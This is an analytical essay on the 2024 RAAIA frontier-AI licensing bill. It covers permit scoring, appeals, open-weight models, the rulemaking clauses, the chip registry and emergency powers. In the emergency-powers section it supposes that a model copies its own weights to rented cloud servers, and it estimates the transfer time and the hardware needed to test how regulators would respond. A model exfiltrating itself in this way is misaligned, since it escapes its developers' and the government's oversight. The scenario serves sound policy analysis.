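The scoring system left much to officials' judgement. Mowshowitz was most uncomfortable with the reputation factor, which he took to mean that following the rules would not entitle a company to a permit. He thought an administration could use it to refuse Elon Musk a permit or to exclude newcomers. He also disliked adding up points, which he considered open to abuse. Chilson wrote that the agency could "arbitrarily condition" its permits.

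Mowshowitz also explained why a licensing agency needs some discretion. Companies can satisfy the wording of a technical rule while defeating its purpose. If officials are not allowed to consider whether a company is acting in bad faith, they have to write rules strict enough to control the worst company and apply them to everyone. He saw no way to avoid this trade-off, but thought CAIP had relied too much on trust.

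The act only partly guarded against favouritism. Choosing panels of judges at random would have offered little protection if the Administrator, who appointed the judges, had picked people with the same bias. According to Mowshowitz, the agency would have had to give reasons for leaving out a listed precaution, so imposing an unnecessary one would have been easier. An applicant could have appealed, but a court would have had trouble overturning a low score for reputation because the act did not say how to measure it.

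Large companies might have had an advantage even if every official was fair. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in Chilson's newsletter, argues that big firms can pay for lawyers and survive a delayed release, while startups, university labs and open-source developers cannot. The act's fee exemptions would not have helped with delays. But few startups or universities could afford to train a frontier model in 2024. The problem would have grown as the cost of training a model of a given ability fell, especially if the agency was slow to raise its thresholds.

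Events in 2026 suggest that the government can favour some companies over others without a licensing law. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticizes an informal White House process in which the government evaluated new models and had companies withhold them from the market. Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to get export controls on one of its models lifted. The article's author thinks formal vetting also has serious faults, but at least allows scientific criticism and appeals, and has limits set by Congress. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accuses the administration of punishing Anthropic while pressing other companies to join a supposedly voluntary programme.

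A statute with written criteria and a right of appeal would probably restrain officials better than private negotiations do. But the Cato Institute also complains that nobody knows what would make a withheld model safe enough to release. The act could have led to the same complaint, because it left the agency to write the standard for passing. The favouritism objection is strong against the reputation factor and the missing standards, but weaker against permits in general, because CAIP could have fixed both faults and kept the permit requirement.

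### Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals

Mowshowitz thought the appeals process was "structurally backwards". Criminal courts let defendants appeal because they treat convicting an innocent person as the worst error. He argued that in licensing dangerous AI, the worst error is approving a model that should not be trained or released, yet the act gave companies several chances to obtain approval. He would have preferred easier requirements and fewer chances to meet them.

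Suppose that a panel and an appeal board each make the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. Without an appeal, the agency wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe systems and wrongly approves 10 percent of unsafe ones. If every refused company appeals, only 1 percent of safe systems are refused, because both bodies must make the same mistake. But the share of unsafe systems approved rises to 19 percent, because the board approves a tenth of the 90 percent that the panel refused.

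The real effect would be smaller, since the board would see much of the same evidence as the panel and would not always consider the case from scratch. But the effect could also get worse if a refused company could apply again, because it would draw a new panel each time. Mowshowitz saw no easy way to handle resubmissions when panels are random.

One reply to this objection is that a permit system already favours caution because a developer cannot proceed until the agency approves. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* makes this point about medicines, where review before sale puts the burden on the manufacturer to prove that a product is safe. Under a more recent federal bill, by contrast, a developer could ask for a quick hearing on an order restricting its model, and the government would have to justify the order, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*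 (2026).

In the other reply, Jules Robins praised the act for favouring refusal when officials disagreed, and for giving a second agency official legal standing to challenge a head who was not cautious enough. This official seems to have been the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, whom Robins worried confidentiality rules could hinder.

It is unclear whether this official could have appealed against a particular panel's approval. If so, Mowshowitz's objection is much weaker, because an unsafe system would have had to survive an appeal as well as win the panel's approval. If not, CAIP could have fixed the process by allowing such appeals. That would have been better than taking appeals away from companies, which needed some protection against arbitrary refusals because the scoring rules were so open-ended.

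### Models with published weights

A company that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back, monitor everyone who runs the model, shut down copies, keep copies out of particular countries or stop users from fine-tuning them. Mowshowitz counted eight considerations in the deployment criteria, since one item combines two dangers, and concluded that an open model would completely fail five of them. Four were traceability, control over where people use the model, control over later changes, and monitoring and shutdown. The fifth was alignment, which users can train away.

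The act required the agency to consider fairly both the risks of open-source frontier systems, such as the difficulty of removing a dangerous one from the market, and their benefits, such as voluntary, collaborative and transparent development. It forbade automatic decisions, so a panel had to apply all the criteria to each open model. Mowshowitz thought a developer might be able to share a high-concern system's source code or data, but he could not see how any reasonable criteria would allow it to share the weights.

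AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that safeguards can exist outside the model. Companies that build applications can filter prompts, banks can block transactions, and firms that make DNA to order can control access to dangerous material. On this view, a model that fails the deployment criteria on its own could still be acceptable if other barriers are strong enough. The act's criteria left little room for this argument because they concerned what the applicant could do, and the applicant does not control banks or DNA suppliers.

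A panel would also have had trouble valuing the benefits of publishing a model. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* reports that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But it acknowledges that there are few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models in particular, so it infers their value from related work, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national GDPs. A panel could have described the possible harm from a particular model in more detail than the benefit of publishing it.

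Mowshowitz is right about models with dangerous capabilities, but his argument is weaker for other models in the high-concern tier. A model could be in that tier merely because it was near the frontier. An open model without dangerous capabilities could do well on the criteria for replication and catastrophic risk, but whether that made up for its failures on other criteria would have depended on scoring rules that nobody had written. Even if the panel refused a permit, the developer could have published the weights later, once better models had appeared and its own had left the tier. The act would probably have delayed open publication of such models more often than it prevented it.

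Chilson wrote that, under the act, open-source projects would have to verify and track the identities of all their users and make sure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe replied that the act would not force all open-source AI projects to track their users. He pointed out that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules to them fairly.

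Green-Lowe did not rebut the charge with either point, because a project can be free of fees and still have to check its users. He also did not dispute or explain the phrase Chilson quoted. Mowshowitz read the rest of the open-source provision as effectively a test of whether a system might be acceptable if it was not truly open, and a system that screened its users would fit that description. The weights criteria also included whether applicants knew who their customers were.

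Chilson still made the duty sound much broader than it was. The permit criteria applied to high-concern systems, and most open-source projects in 2024 were far below that level. But identifying users was probably one of the few ways to improve a weak application for an open model near the frontier, and a project that screens everyone who downloads its weights is no longer open in the usual sense.

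## The new federal administration and its power to make rules

CAIP left much of the permit system for the new agency to write, so the draft described in detail who would run the agency, how fast it could make rules, and what Congress and the courts could do about a rule they objected to.

### Leadership and staff

The President would have appointed the Administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. The agency would have sent Congress an annual report with statistics on its work.

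The Deputy Administrator for Public Interest was apparently the official Robins praised as a check on an Administrator who was not cautious enough. Companies have the money and motive to sue over a rule that is too strict, but members of the public can rarely sue over one that is too lax, because they have to show that it harms them personally. A deputy with legal standing could have brought those suits. But an official who sues the Administrator needs protection from dismissal, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has made it harder for Congress to provide it.

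According to Mowshowitz's summary, senior officials would have faced strict rules on conflicts of interest. They could not own stock in related companies or have worked at a frontier AI laboratory in the previous three years. For three years after leaving, they could not lobby, and they could accept only "reasonable compensation". Mowshowitz worried about officials moving back and forth between the agency and the industry, but also that these rules were too harsh.

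The bar on recent employment would have kept many of the people who knew frontier models best out of senior posts. A candidate in April 2024 would have had to leave the laboratories by April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An engineer who resigned the day the act passed would have become eligible 36 months later, six months after the agency's deadline for rules on deploying extremely high-concern systems. The agency could still have hired such people as technical staff.

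The agency could also have hired faster than the government normally does and paid up to 150 percent of base pay in many posts. Base pay on the ordinary federal scale reached about $160,000 in 2024, so the maximum would have been about $240,000. Mowshowitz thought this flexibility necessary, but the agency would still have paid far less than the leading laboratories paid experienced researchers.

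Robins considered the act's heavy reliance on committed top officials one of its biggest failings. A President who opposed AI regulation could have chosen an Administrator who wrote weak rules, or wrote them late. As Chilson noted in Reason, the act included criminal penalties for agency employees who "willfully and intentionally" refused to do their duties. But prosecutors would have had trouble using these penalties against an official who was merely slow or lenient.

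### A new agency or an office in an existing one

Mowshowitz asked an acquaintance who works on political causes unrelated to AI to read the draft, without first giving his own opinion. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but thought CAIP had made a serious mistake in proposing a new agency, because an office inside an existing department would have had less trouble with logistics, enforcement and getting started. Mowshowitz found this plausible, but he counted the need for a distinctive culture, speed and talented staff in favor of a new agency, and he left the question open.

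The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, had listed similar considerations in a memo on AI regulators in general (SCSP, 2023). A standalone agency would build expertise and institutional memory, respond more flexibly to new technology, and catch problems that fall between existing agencies. But it could be expensive and slow to set up, and might struggle to find qualified people.

The act's deadlines strengthen the acquaintance's objection. The act allowed 12 months for defining an extremely high-concern system, and writing that rule alone could have taken the whole year. But first the President would have had to nominate an Administrator, the Senate to hold hearings and vote, and the Administrator to hire people who could write the definition.

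Experience since then shows the opposite danger, that the oversight office will be too weak. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US government office for overseeing frontier AI development, is part of a standards institute in the Commerce Department. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the office has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. In 2026 it played only a minor part when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6.

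This is only moderate evidence for a new agency, because CAISI has no licensing power, and an office with the act's permit authority would have been much harder to ignore wherever it was placed in government. But an official deep inside a department can be overruled before the President hears the argument, while the head of a separate agency can at least appeal to the President directly. Recent drafters have still preferred the existing department. The federal bill of July 2026 would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint an under secretary for AI security, with what Rep. Trahan's office calls "narrow" rulemaking power.

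### The rulemaking section

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that agencies can update technical definitions faster than Congress can amend a law, but section 6 of the act gave the agency much more power than that. Chilson singled out the section as a six-paragraph attempt to avoid every check from Congress or the courts. Mowshowitz read it closely only after Chilson complained about it.

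The table compares its main clauses, and the severability clause in section 21, with ordinary federal law.

| Subject | Ordinary law | RAAIA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| When a major rule takes effect | Normally at least 60 days after Congress receives it | At once, if the Administrator finds the delay too dangerous |
| Reissuing a rule that Congress rejected | Forbidden if the new rule is "substantially the same" | Allowed if one material threshold or consequence differs by at least 20 percent |
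| Rules on major economic or political questions | The agency needs clear authorization from Congress | Congress declares that it intends a broad delegation |
| Court review of a stricter rule | A court can set aside a rule that is unlawful or badly reasoned | A court needs clear and convincing evidence on one of two points |
| An unconstitutional provision | Courts strike it and usually keep the rest of the law | Courts amend it |

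### Urgent rules

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quick way to cancel an agency's rule. Both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, which senators cannot filibuster, and the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto. A major rule, broadly one with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year, normally cannot take effect for 60 days, so that Congress has time to act.

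The act would have let the Administrator skip the wait when necessary to reduce or contain a major security risk. The Administrator would have had to notify Congress in writing, and Congress could still have cancelled the rule afterwards. For example, if the agency had learned that a cheap modification made a common type of model good at designing pathogens, it could have put a new restriction into force on the day it finished the rule. Developers would have had to obey the restriction while Congress debated it.

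The Congressional Review Act has an exception for emergencies and national security that only the President can invoke, by executive order. CAIP's draft copied the exception almost word for word but gave the decision to the Administrator. Chilson wrote in Reason that the draft tried to exempt the Administrator from the Act. This is an overstatement, since the agency still had to submit its rules and Congress could still reject them.

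Mowshowitz thought the clause reasonable, partly because he believed a court could review whether a major security risk existed. He may have been wrong, because the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it, and the Administrator's finding would have been one. A company could have challenged the rule itself, but only under the model law's demanding standard for court review.

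### The 20 percent clause

Once Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorizes it. The Congressional Review Act does not define the phrase. Under CAIP's own test, a rule counted as different if it changed at least one material threshold or material consequence by at least 20 percent.

Suppose the agency required a permit to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, with a fine of $1 million for violations, and Congress cancelled the rule. The agency could then have tried any of these replacements:

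| Replacement | Threshold | Fine | Safe under the 20 percent clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $1 million | No; the ordinary test applies |
| B | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $1 million | Yes |
| C | 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $1 million | Yes, though it is stricter than the rejected rule |
| D | 10²⁵ FLOP | $1.2 million | Yes, if the fine is a material consequence |

Replacement B would have made little difference to developers. By the usual estimate of training compute, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches the rejected threshold after about 24 trillion tokens and the new one after about 29 trillion. In Epoch AI's median projection, the largest training runs grow by 20 percent in about six weeks. Replacements C and D would have been worse from Congress's point of view, because the agency could have answered a rejection by making the rule harsher.

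The agency could also have combined this clause with the one on urgent rules, by issuing replacement B and putting it into force immediately. Congress would then have had to pass a second resolution to stop it. A President who supported the agency could have vetoed that resolution, so Congress might have needed two-thirds of both chambers each time. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson here, called the use of a changed penalty "clearly shenanigans", and wanted CAIP to delete the clause. He suggested instead that an agency flag any rule that might resemble a rejected one, so that Congress could quickly send it back or accept it.

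CAIP had a real problem to solve. The ban on similar rules has no end date, and an agency cannot be sure how much it must change a cancelled rule. In 2017 Congress cancelled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made oil and mining companies disclose payments to governments. Another statute still required the commission to write such a rule, but it did not adopt a different version until December 2020. A delay that long could be dangerous in AI. But CAIP could have required the new rule to answer Congress's objections. Changing an arbitrary number by 20 percent would not necessarily do that.

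The clause also contains a drafting error. As Mowshowitz quotes it, it cites section 802(b)(2) of title 5 of the US Code, but the ban on similar rules is in section 801(b)(2). A neighbouring clause, which protects the agency's emergency powers, cites section 11, which deals with permit appeals, instead of section 16, which contains those powers. Both errors would have been easy to correct, but they suggest that nobody had checked this part of the draft closely.

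### The major questions clause

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it can decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court announced the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a broad reading of the Environmental Protection Agency's power over carbon emissions from power plants. Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) warned that the Court might use it against any federal effort to regulate AI. To get around this risk, the article suggested that the government buy AI services only from companies that follow voluntary standards.

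CAIP tried to satisfy the doctrine directly. In the clause, Congress would have declared its intent to let the agency reduce major security risks by "any and all of the methods described in this Act". The agency could have made policy judgements about which safety measures were necessary, and courts would have had to interpret the act broadly.

Whether such a declaration works depends on the doctrine's purpose. Ray (2024) says in *The Major Questions Doctrine* that it ensures Congress knows what it is doing when it delegates power. On that view, the clause should carry considerable weight, because members of Congress who voted for it should have known that it gave the agency broad powers. Capozzi (2025), another defender of the doctrine, also bases it on the Constitution's requirement that Congress itself legislate on important subjects. A judge who holds that view might object that a general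 statement of intent leaves the important decisions to the agency.

Leske (2026), a critic, argues that the doctrine is now a clear-statement rule that courts use to block agencies even where Congress has given them power. If he is right, judges would look for specific authority behind each rule and give the general declaration little weight. The core of the act would probably survive, because its text plainly authorizes permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment. Courts would be more likely to block the agency if it stretched a definition to cover something Congress had not mentioned, such as a company that only builds applications on other firms' models.

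Mowshowitz disliked the sound of the clause but defended its purpose, because he did not expect Congress to keep up with detailed decisions about AI. He thought the clause pushed towards unlimited power for the agency without granting it. The phrase "described in this Act" supports him, because under the clause the agency could choose freely among the listed methods but could not invent new ones.

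### Court review of stricter rules

The act replaced courts' usual tests with a special standard for any rule that made a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI stricter. A court could weaken or overturn such a rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would not pose major security risks, or that the rule exceeded the Administrator's authority. This standard of proof is higher than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases but lower than the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials.

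If the agency lowered a benchmark threshold from 80 to 60 percent and ignored a detailed comment showing that the benchmark measured nothing dangerous, a developer could win under ordinary law by pointing to the unanswered comment. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the EPA had probably failed to answer an important objection. Under the act, the developer would also have to prove that restoring the old threshold would pose no major security risks, which is very hard to do for technology that, according to the act, nobody fully understands.

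The standard did not apply to rules that relaxed the requirements, so a safety group could have challenged a looser rule more easily than a company could challenge a stricter one. The agency also had to make special findings before loosening a requirement. Chilson complained in Reason about these limits on judicial review and the shortened deadlines for appeals. In a published reply, Green-Lowe discussed other parts of the act and did not defend the rulemaking section.

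There is a reasonable case for giving the administration's rules some protection from the courts. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) describes how state attorneys general from the party opposed to the President often file cases where a single sympathetic judge will hear them. One such judge could have suspended a safety rule nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions but left open whether a judge can still set aside a federal rule for everyone.

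CAIP's solution was much broader than that problem. CAIP could have proposed sending all challenges to one appeals court and requiring judges to keep a rule in force while they heard the case. This would have prevented sudden gaps without protecting badly reasoned rules. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress took nearly the opposite approach, supporting a power to restrict AI models temporarily but with judicial review, access to the courts and possibly congressional overrides as safeguards.

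Mowshowitz's first instinct was that a judge would laugh at the clause, though Gemini predicted that courts would respect it. He noticed that it was narrow and still allowed some review, and he assumed that courts would strike down a rule that went much too far. Courts would probably have treated the clause's two parts differently. Congress can change the standard for reviewing an agency's reasoning, so a court might have accepted that part. But whether a rule exceeds an agency's authority is mostly a question of law, which judges answer by reading the statute, so a standard of proof makes little sense there.

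### The severability clause

When a court finds part of a law unconstitutional, it has to decide whether the rest can stand. Many statutes include a severability clause, in which legislators ask courts to keep the rest. CAIP began its clause by warning that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. The rest of the act would stay in force unless keeping it would be counterproductive for reducing major security risks. If striking an invalid portion would leave the act ineffective, CAIP asked courts to amend that portion to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution allowed.

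Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, wrote that the clause came close to declaring AI too scary for the government to follow the Constitution. Mowshowitz agreed at first but changed his mind. He pointed out that the clause's second part is weaker than an ordinary severability clause, because a court could strike more of the act if keeping a fragment would make matters worse. He also saw nothing wrong with asking courts to carry out Congress's purpose by constitutional means.

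Mowshowitz's example was the 2012 case on the Affordable Care Act, in which the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to buy health insurance as a tax. If the Court had decided that the requirement was not a tax, a clause like CAIP's would have let the justices turn it into one. Congress could have changed the law again if it disliked the result. He called this good law, but acknowledged that the legal system does not allow it by default and that he might be misunderstanding something.

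Mittelsteadt's description is unfair, since the clause told courts to stay within the Constitution. But Mowshowitz passes quickly over the main difficulty, that writing laws is Congress's job. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court declined to repair a statute by rewriting an agency's duties, because such "editorial freedom" belongs to the legislature. Congress probably cannot solve this by authorizing courts to rewrite laws, because the Constitution limits both what judges may do and what Congress may ask of them.

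A court would also have had no good way to choose the amendment. Suppose it held that the permit for model weights violated the free-speech rights of developers who publish them. It could have limited the permit to the most dangerous models, required a faster decision, or replaced the permit with a waiting period. To find which version reduced risk the most, a judge would have had to compare AI policies without any text from Congress on how to choose between them.

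Courts have more modest ways to save a statute. They can read an ambiguous provision narrowly, or forbid its use against certain people while leaving it in force for others. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court repaired the patent system by refusing to enforce one provision in some circumstances, and this refusal gave the agency's director power to review its judges' decisions. So a court could have achieved some of what CAIP wanted without accepting the invitation to write new text.

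CAIP could have made this much safer by writing the alternatives itself. Congress did so in a 1985 budget law, which included a second procedure that would take effect if the courts struck down the first. The Supreme Court struck down the first in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the second took its place. An AI law could likewise require developers to give the agency 60 days' notice before publishing weights if a court rejects the permit for them.

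### Supreme Court decisions since the draft

On June 28, 2024, eleven weeks after CAIP released the act, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Since 1984, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright* ended the doctrine and required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency applying the act could no longer have expected a court to accept its reading of "very near the frontier" just because that reading was reasonable.

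The decision does less damage to powers Congress expressly grants. The Court said judges should respect a statute that gives an agency discretion, for example by authorizing it to define a term. The Institute for Law & AI cites a pesticide law under which "pest" includes any organism the agency's head declares a pest. The act's instruction to define extremely high-concern systems was a grant of this kind. The agency would still have had to write a reasonable definition, but a court could not simply have substituted its own.

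*Loper Bright* also makes the major questions doctrine less important to the outcome. Leske, interviewed for Iafolla's *Trump Seeks Lasting Deregulation by Disavowing Agency Authority*, asked whether courts need the doctrine now that they analyse an agency's authority independently. In the tariff case *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), for example, six justices held that a law allowing the President to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not authorize tariffs. Three of them relied on the doctrine, while the other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute. Precise grants of power would therefore help an AI agency more than a general request for broad interpretation.

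Congress can also delegate too much power to an agency, even in a clearly written statute. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" that guides the agency. Opponents of federal regulation hoped the Court would tighten this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a challenge to the charges that fund telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers. On June 27, 2025, the Court upheld the charges by six votes to three. It asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power, and it did not require a numerical limit on the amount raised.

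The act would probably pass that test for most of its rules. It states a general policy of reducing major security risks, and it lists the permits the agency can require and the factors the agency must consider. The case is weaker for the top tier, because the act gives the agency five considerations for defining it but no starting definition. The act's criminal penalties add some doubt, since the Court has never settled whether Congress must give more guidance when breaking an agency's rule is a crime.

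*Consumers' Research* also supports the act's use of private experts. The Court allowed a private company to calculate the charges because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. The act's permit panels would similarly have used private technical evaluators to advise the officials who decided. The 2025 edition relied more on outsiders, but it still had a federal office review the private audits before issuing a deployment permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025).

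Chilson objected in *Reason* that funding the agency from fees and fines would limit Congress's control over its budget. In May 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. The Court required only that a law identify the source of the money and its purpose. Chilson's objection is therefore weak as a constitutional argument, but it is still a good practical one. A yearly budget vote is one of the few ways Congress can restrain an agency without the President's agreement to a new law, and the act made several of the others harder to use.

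## Hardware monitoring and emergency powers

In an emergency, the act would have let officials skip permit panels and rulemaking and order AI companies to stop. Such an order works only if officials know which computers to stop, and they would have gotten that information from a federal registry of AI chips.

### The chip registry

Section 12 of the act provided for tracking "high performance" AI hardware. According to Chilson's article in Reason, anyone who wanted to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip would have had to file a form, and failing to do so would have been a crime. If a data centre ordered 10,000 chips, the data centre, the seller and the trucking company would each have had to file. Officials could have compared the forms to spot a shipment that left the seller but never reached the buyer.

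The forms would have shown who had the chips, but not what the owners were computing with them. Other parts of the act would have provided some of that information. The developer of a medium-concern system had to register the training location and maximum compute, and a data centre applying for a hardware permit had to explain how it identified its customers. An official could have compared the chips at a site with the training plans registered there. If a site had 5,000 chips and no registered plan, the agency would have known to ask about it, though the site might only have been running finished models for customers. According to Chilson, the Administrator could also issue subpoenas, compel testimony and conduct raids, even for "proactive" investigations.

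CAIP had long treated control of hardware as a condition for stopping unsafe AI. Larsen argued in 2023 that governments could hold it back only if they had already secured computing resources, and CAIP's press statement of April 2024 called for both monitoring frontier AI and rapid intervention. An order to stop has to name a company and its machines, and somebody has to check that the machines have stopped. Officials cannot easily search for the software, because people can copy a model's weights in secret. Chips are easier to find, since a large collection of them needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

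The registry would have been most useful for finding sites of about a thousand chips, because the largest sites are easy to find without it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems, reports that the leading one in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. A thousand chips could reach the act's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. At the same power per chip as Colossus, they would need 1.5 megawatts, as much as 1,250 households, and could fit in an ordinary warehouse.

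A registry can also make a halt narrower. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank that studies national security, points out that US officials cannot reliably tell who holds AI chips after export, so export controls apply regardless of who the user is. If officials did not know where an escaped model could run, they would face similar pressure to shut down the whole industry.

Mowshowitz wanted the act to specify which hardware counted as "high performance". The Commerce Department gave exact numbers when it proposed its own reporting rule in September 2024, as the law firm Akin explains in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. That is the peak speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, so the rule would have covered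 very few sites. It would have been much less burdensome than CAIP's registry, but the government would have learned nothing from it about the warehouse.

### Training on scattered computers

Robins thought the act failed to address developers who train a frontier model without gathering specialized chips in one place. A Google paper had recently raised this possibility, and Robins acknowledged that CAIP had started drafting the act long before the paper appeared. Robins compared the method to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which volunteers lent their home computers to analyse radio signals. Mowshowitz agreed that governments could eventually lose the ability to monitor compute, which would make all their options worse. But he expected that, for some time, scattered training would remain very inefficient and hard to scale up to dangerous models.

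A rough calculation supports him for the largest models. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card of the time, has about a sixth of the H100's peak speed for this kind of work. Matching GPT-4's training compute in a month would take about 21,000 H100s, or 126,000 gaming cards at the same efficiency. If slow home connections cut efficiency to a quarter, the project would need about half a million cards, and it could hardly recruit that many in secret. A run at the 10²⁴ threshold would still need about 24,000 cards, but CNAS notes that the hardware needed for a given dangerous capability falls as chips and algorithms improve.

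The registry's effectiveness would have depended on the definition of high-performance hardware, which is missing. If gaming cards counted, the agency could have tracked them, but millions of people would have had to file a form to buy or sell one. If they did not count, a developer could have trained a model on them without the registry showing it. The registry would have worked better for tracking a company that spread specialized chips over dozens of small sites, because the forms applied to each chip. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, each site could have stayed below the reporting threshold.

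### Who could act, and for how long

The Administrator could act without waiting for the President. CAIP's press statement describes the powers as a response to "imminent AI threats", and the one clause of the emergency section that Mowshowitz quotes refers to an "imminent major security risk". The Administrator would therefore probably have had to find that a danger was both very large and imminent.

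The President could declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security. The declaration could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. Mowshowitz lists what it allowed the government to do:

- suspend permits
- stop actions related to frontier AI, such as training or deploying a model
- require safety precautions
- seize model weights
- limit access to hardware
- impose a general moratorium
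- take "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the Administrator considered necessary against an imminent major security risk

According to Chilson, once the President declared an emergency, the Administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software, have guards remove people from a building, and call on the FBI and the US Marshals. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take steps within their power to comply would commit a felony.

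The one-year limit was stricter than the ordinary law on emergencies. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a President can renew an emergency every year, and Congress can end it only by passing a resolution that the President may veto. Presidents have kept Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran in force for more than four decades. Under CAIP's draft, an AI emergency would have ended after a year if Congress did nothing. A President might have tried to avoid the limit by declaring a new emergency the next day, and a court would have had to decide whether it was really new.

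In the rulemaking section, the clause meant to keep rulemaking procedures from limiting the emergency powers mistakenly cited Section 11 instead of Section 16. Most likely the powers were in Section 11 of an earlier version, and nobody updated the reference when CAIP moved them. A company fighting a general moratorium could have argued that the moratorium was really a rule and that the act did not exempt it from the usual procedures. Judges usually correct obvious drafting errors, so the argument would probably have failed, but the company could still have litigated it while the government was trying to stop a dangerous system.

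### Two months or six

Chilson wrote that the Administrator could "on his own authority" shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months. Green-Lowe replied that Chilson had inflated the figure and that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Mowshowitz gives one year for a presidential declaration and mentions neither shorter period.

Green-Lowe's and Mowshowitz's accounts fit together, because they describe different stages:

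| Who decides | How long the powers last |
|---|---|
| The Administrator alone | Two months |
| The President | Up to one year |
| Congress | As long as Congress allows |

Chilson's figure of six months does not match any of these stages. It may come from a separate limit on the Administrator's orders, which would have applied only if the President approved them within the first two months. If so, Chilson reported a real number but omitted the condition. Neither he nor Green-Lowe quoted the clause, but two months is better supported because Green-Lowe ran the organization that wrote it and described exactly what would make the powers lapse.

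Most of Chilson's complaint still applies after the correction. Green-Lowe defended the two-month period as a reasonable precaution for "true AI emergencies", and he did not deny that one appointed official could have stopped an entire industry for that long.

### A model that copies itself

Suppose a company that has all its permits discovers that its newest model has copied its own weights out of the data centre. The copies are running on rented servers at two American cloud companies.

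On day 1 the Administrator could suspend the company's permits, order it to shut the model down, and order the two cloud companies to stop the copies. If Chilson is right about the order of events, officials could not yet seize equipment or remove people from a building, because those powers required a presidential declaration.

The Administrator would almost certainly be too late to prevent the first copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send in under half an hour. The order would mainly help officials find and stop copies that were already running. A model of that size fits in the memory of about 30 H100s, or four standard servers, so a registry that recorded every chip would be far more useful than a list of giant clusters. Cloud companies would still have to work out which customer's account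 the model was using.

What happened next would depend on the President. The table treats two months as 60 days.

| | If the President never approves | If the President declares an emergency on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The Administrator's orders apply | The Administrator's orders apply |
| Day 61 | The orders have lapsed and the ordinary permit rules apply | The declaration applies, and officials can seize weights and hardware |
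| After a year | The ordinary permit rules apply | The declaration ends on about day 395 unless Congress extends it |

Even if the orders had lapsed on day 61, the government would have kept some power. The cloud companies would have had no permit to possess the weights, and the developer would have needed a new permit for any substantial change to the model. If Chilson's figure were correct, the Administrator's orders would have continued until about day 180 without action by the President.

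None of these orders would have bound a cloud company outside American jurisdiction. This is a serious gap, because a model that could rent servers in Virginia could probably rent them in Singapore too. One LessWrong commenter on Mowshowitz's review asked where the act's plan for diplomacy was and wanted the State Department to negotiate a worldwide version of the agency.

### Pretexts and improvisation

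Chilson called the emergency powers "dictatorial". The main danger is that a President would declare an emergency without a real one, for a reason such as punishing a company or taking control of its technology. Mowshowitz supports the powers but concedes that a government will create emergencies if they allow it to break the law.

The 2026 tariff case shows that this worry is realistic, since importers paid the unauthorized tariffs for months before the Supreme Court ruled. Emergency measures could likewise ruin an AI company before it wins its case.

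The residual power would have made abuse easier. Any action under it would have had to fit the statutory scheme and address an imminent major security risk. But the Administrator would have decided what was necessary, and a judge reviewing an order might have asked only whether the Administrator sincerely believed it was necessary. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also includes a residual emergency power, but subjects it to "prompt judicial review". Mowshowitz's summary of the act's emergency section does not mention such review.

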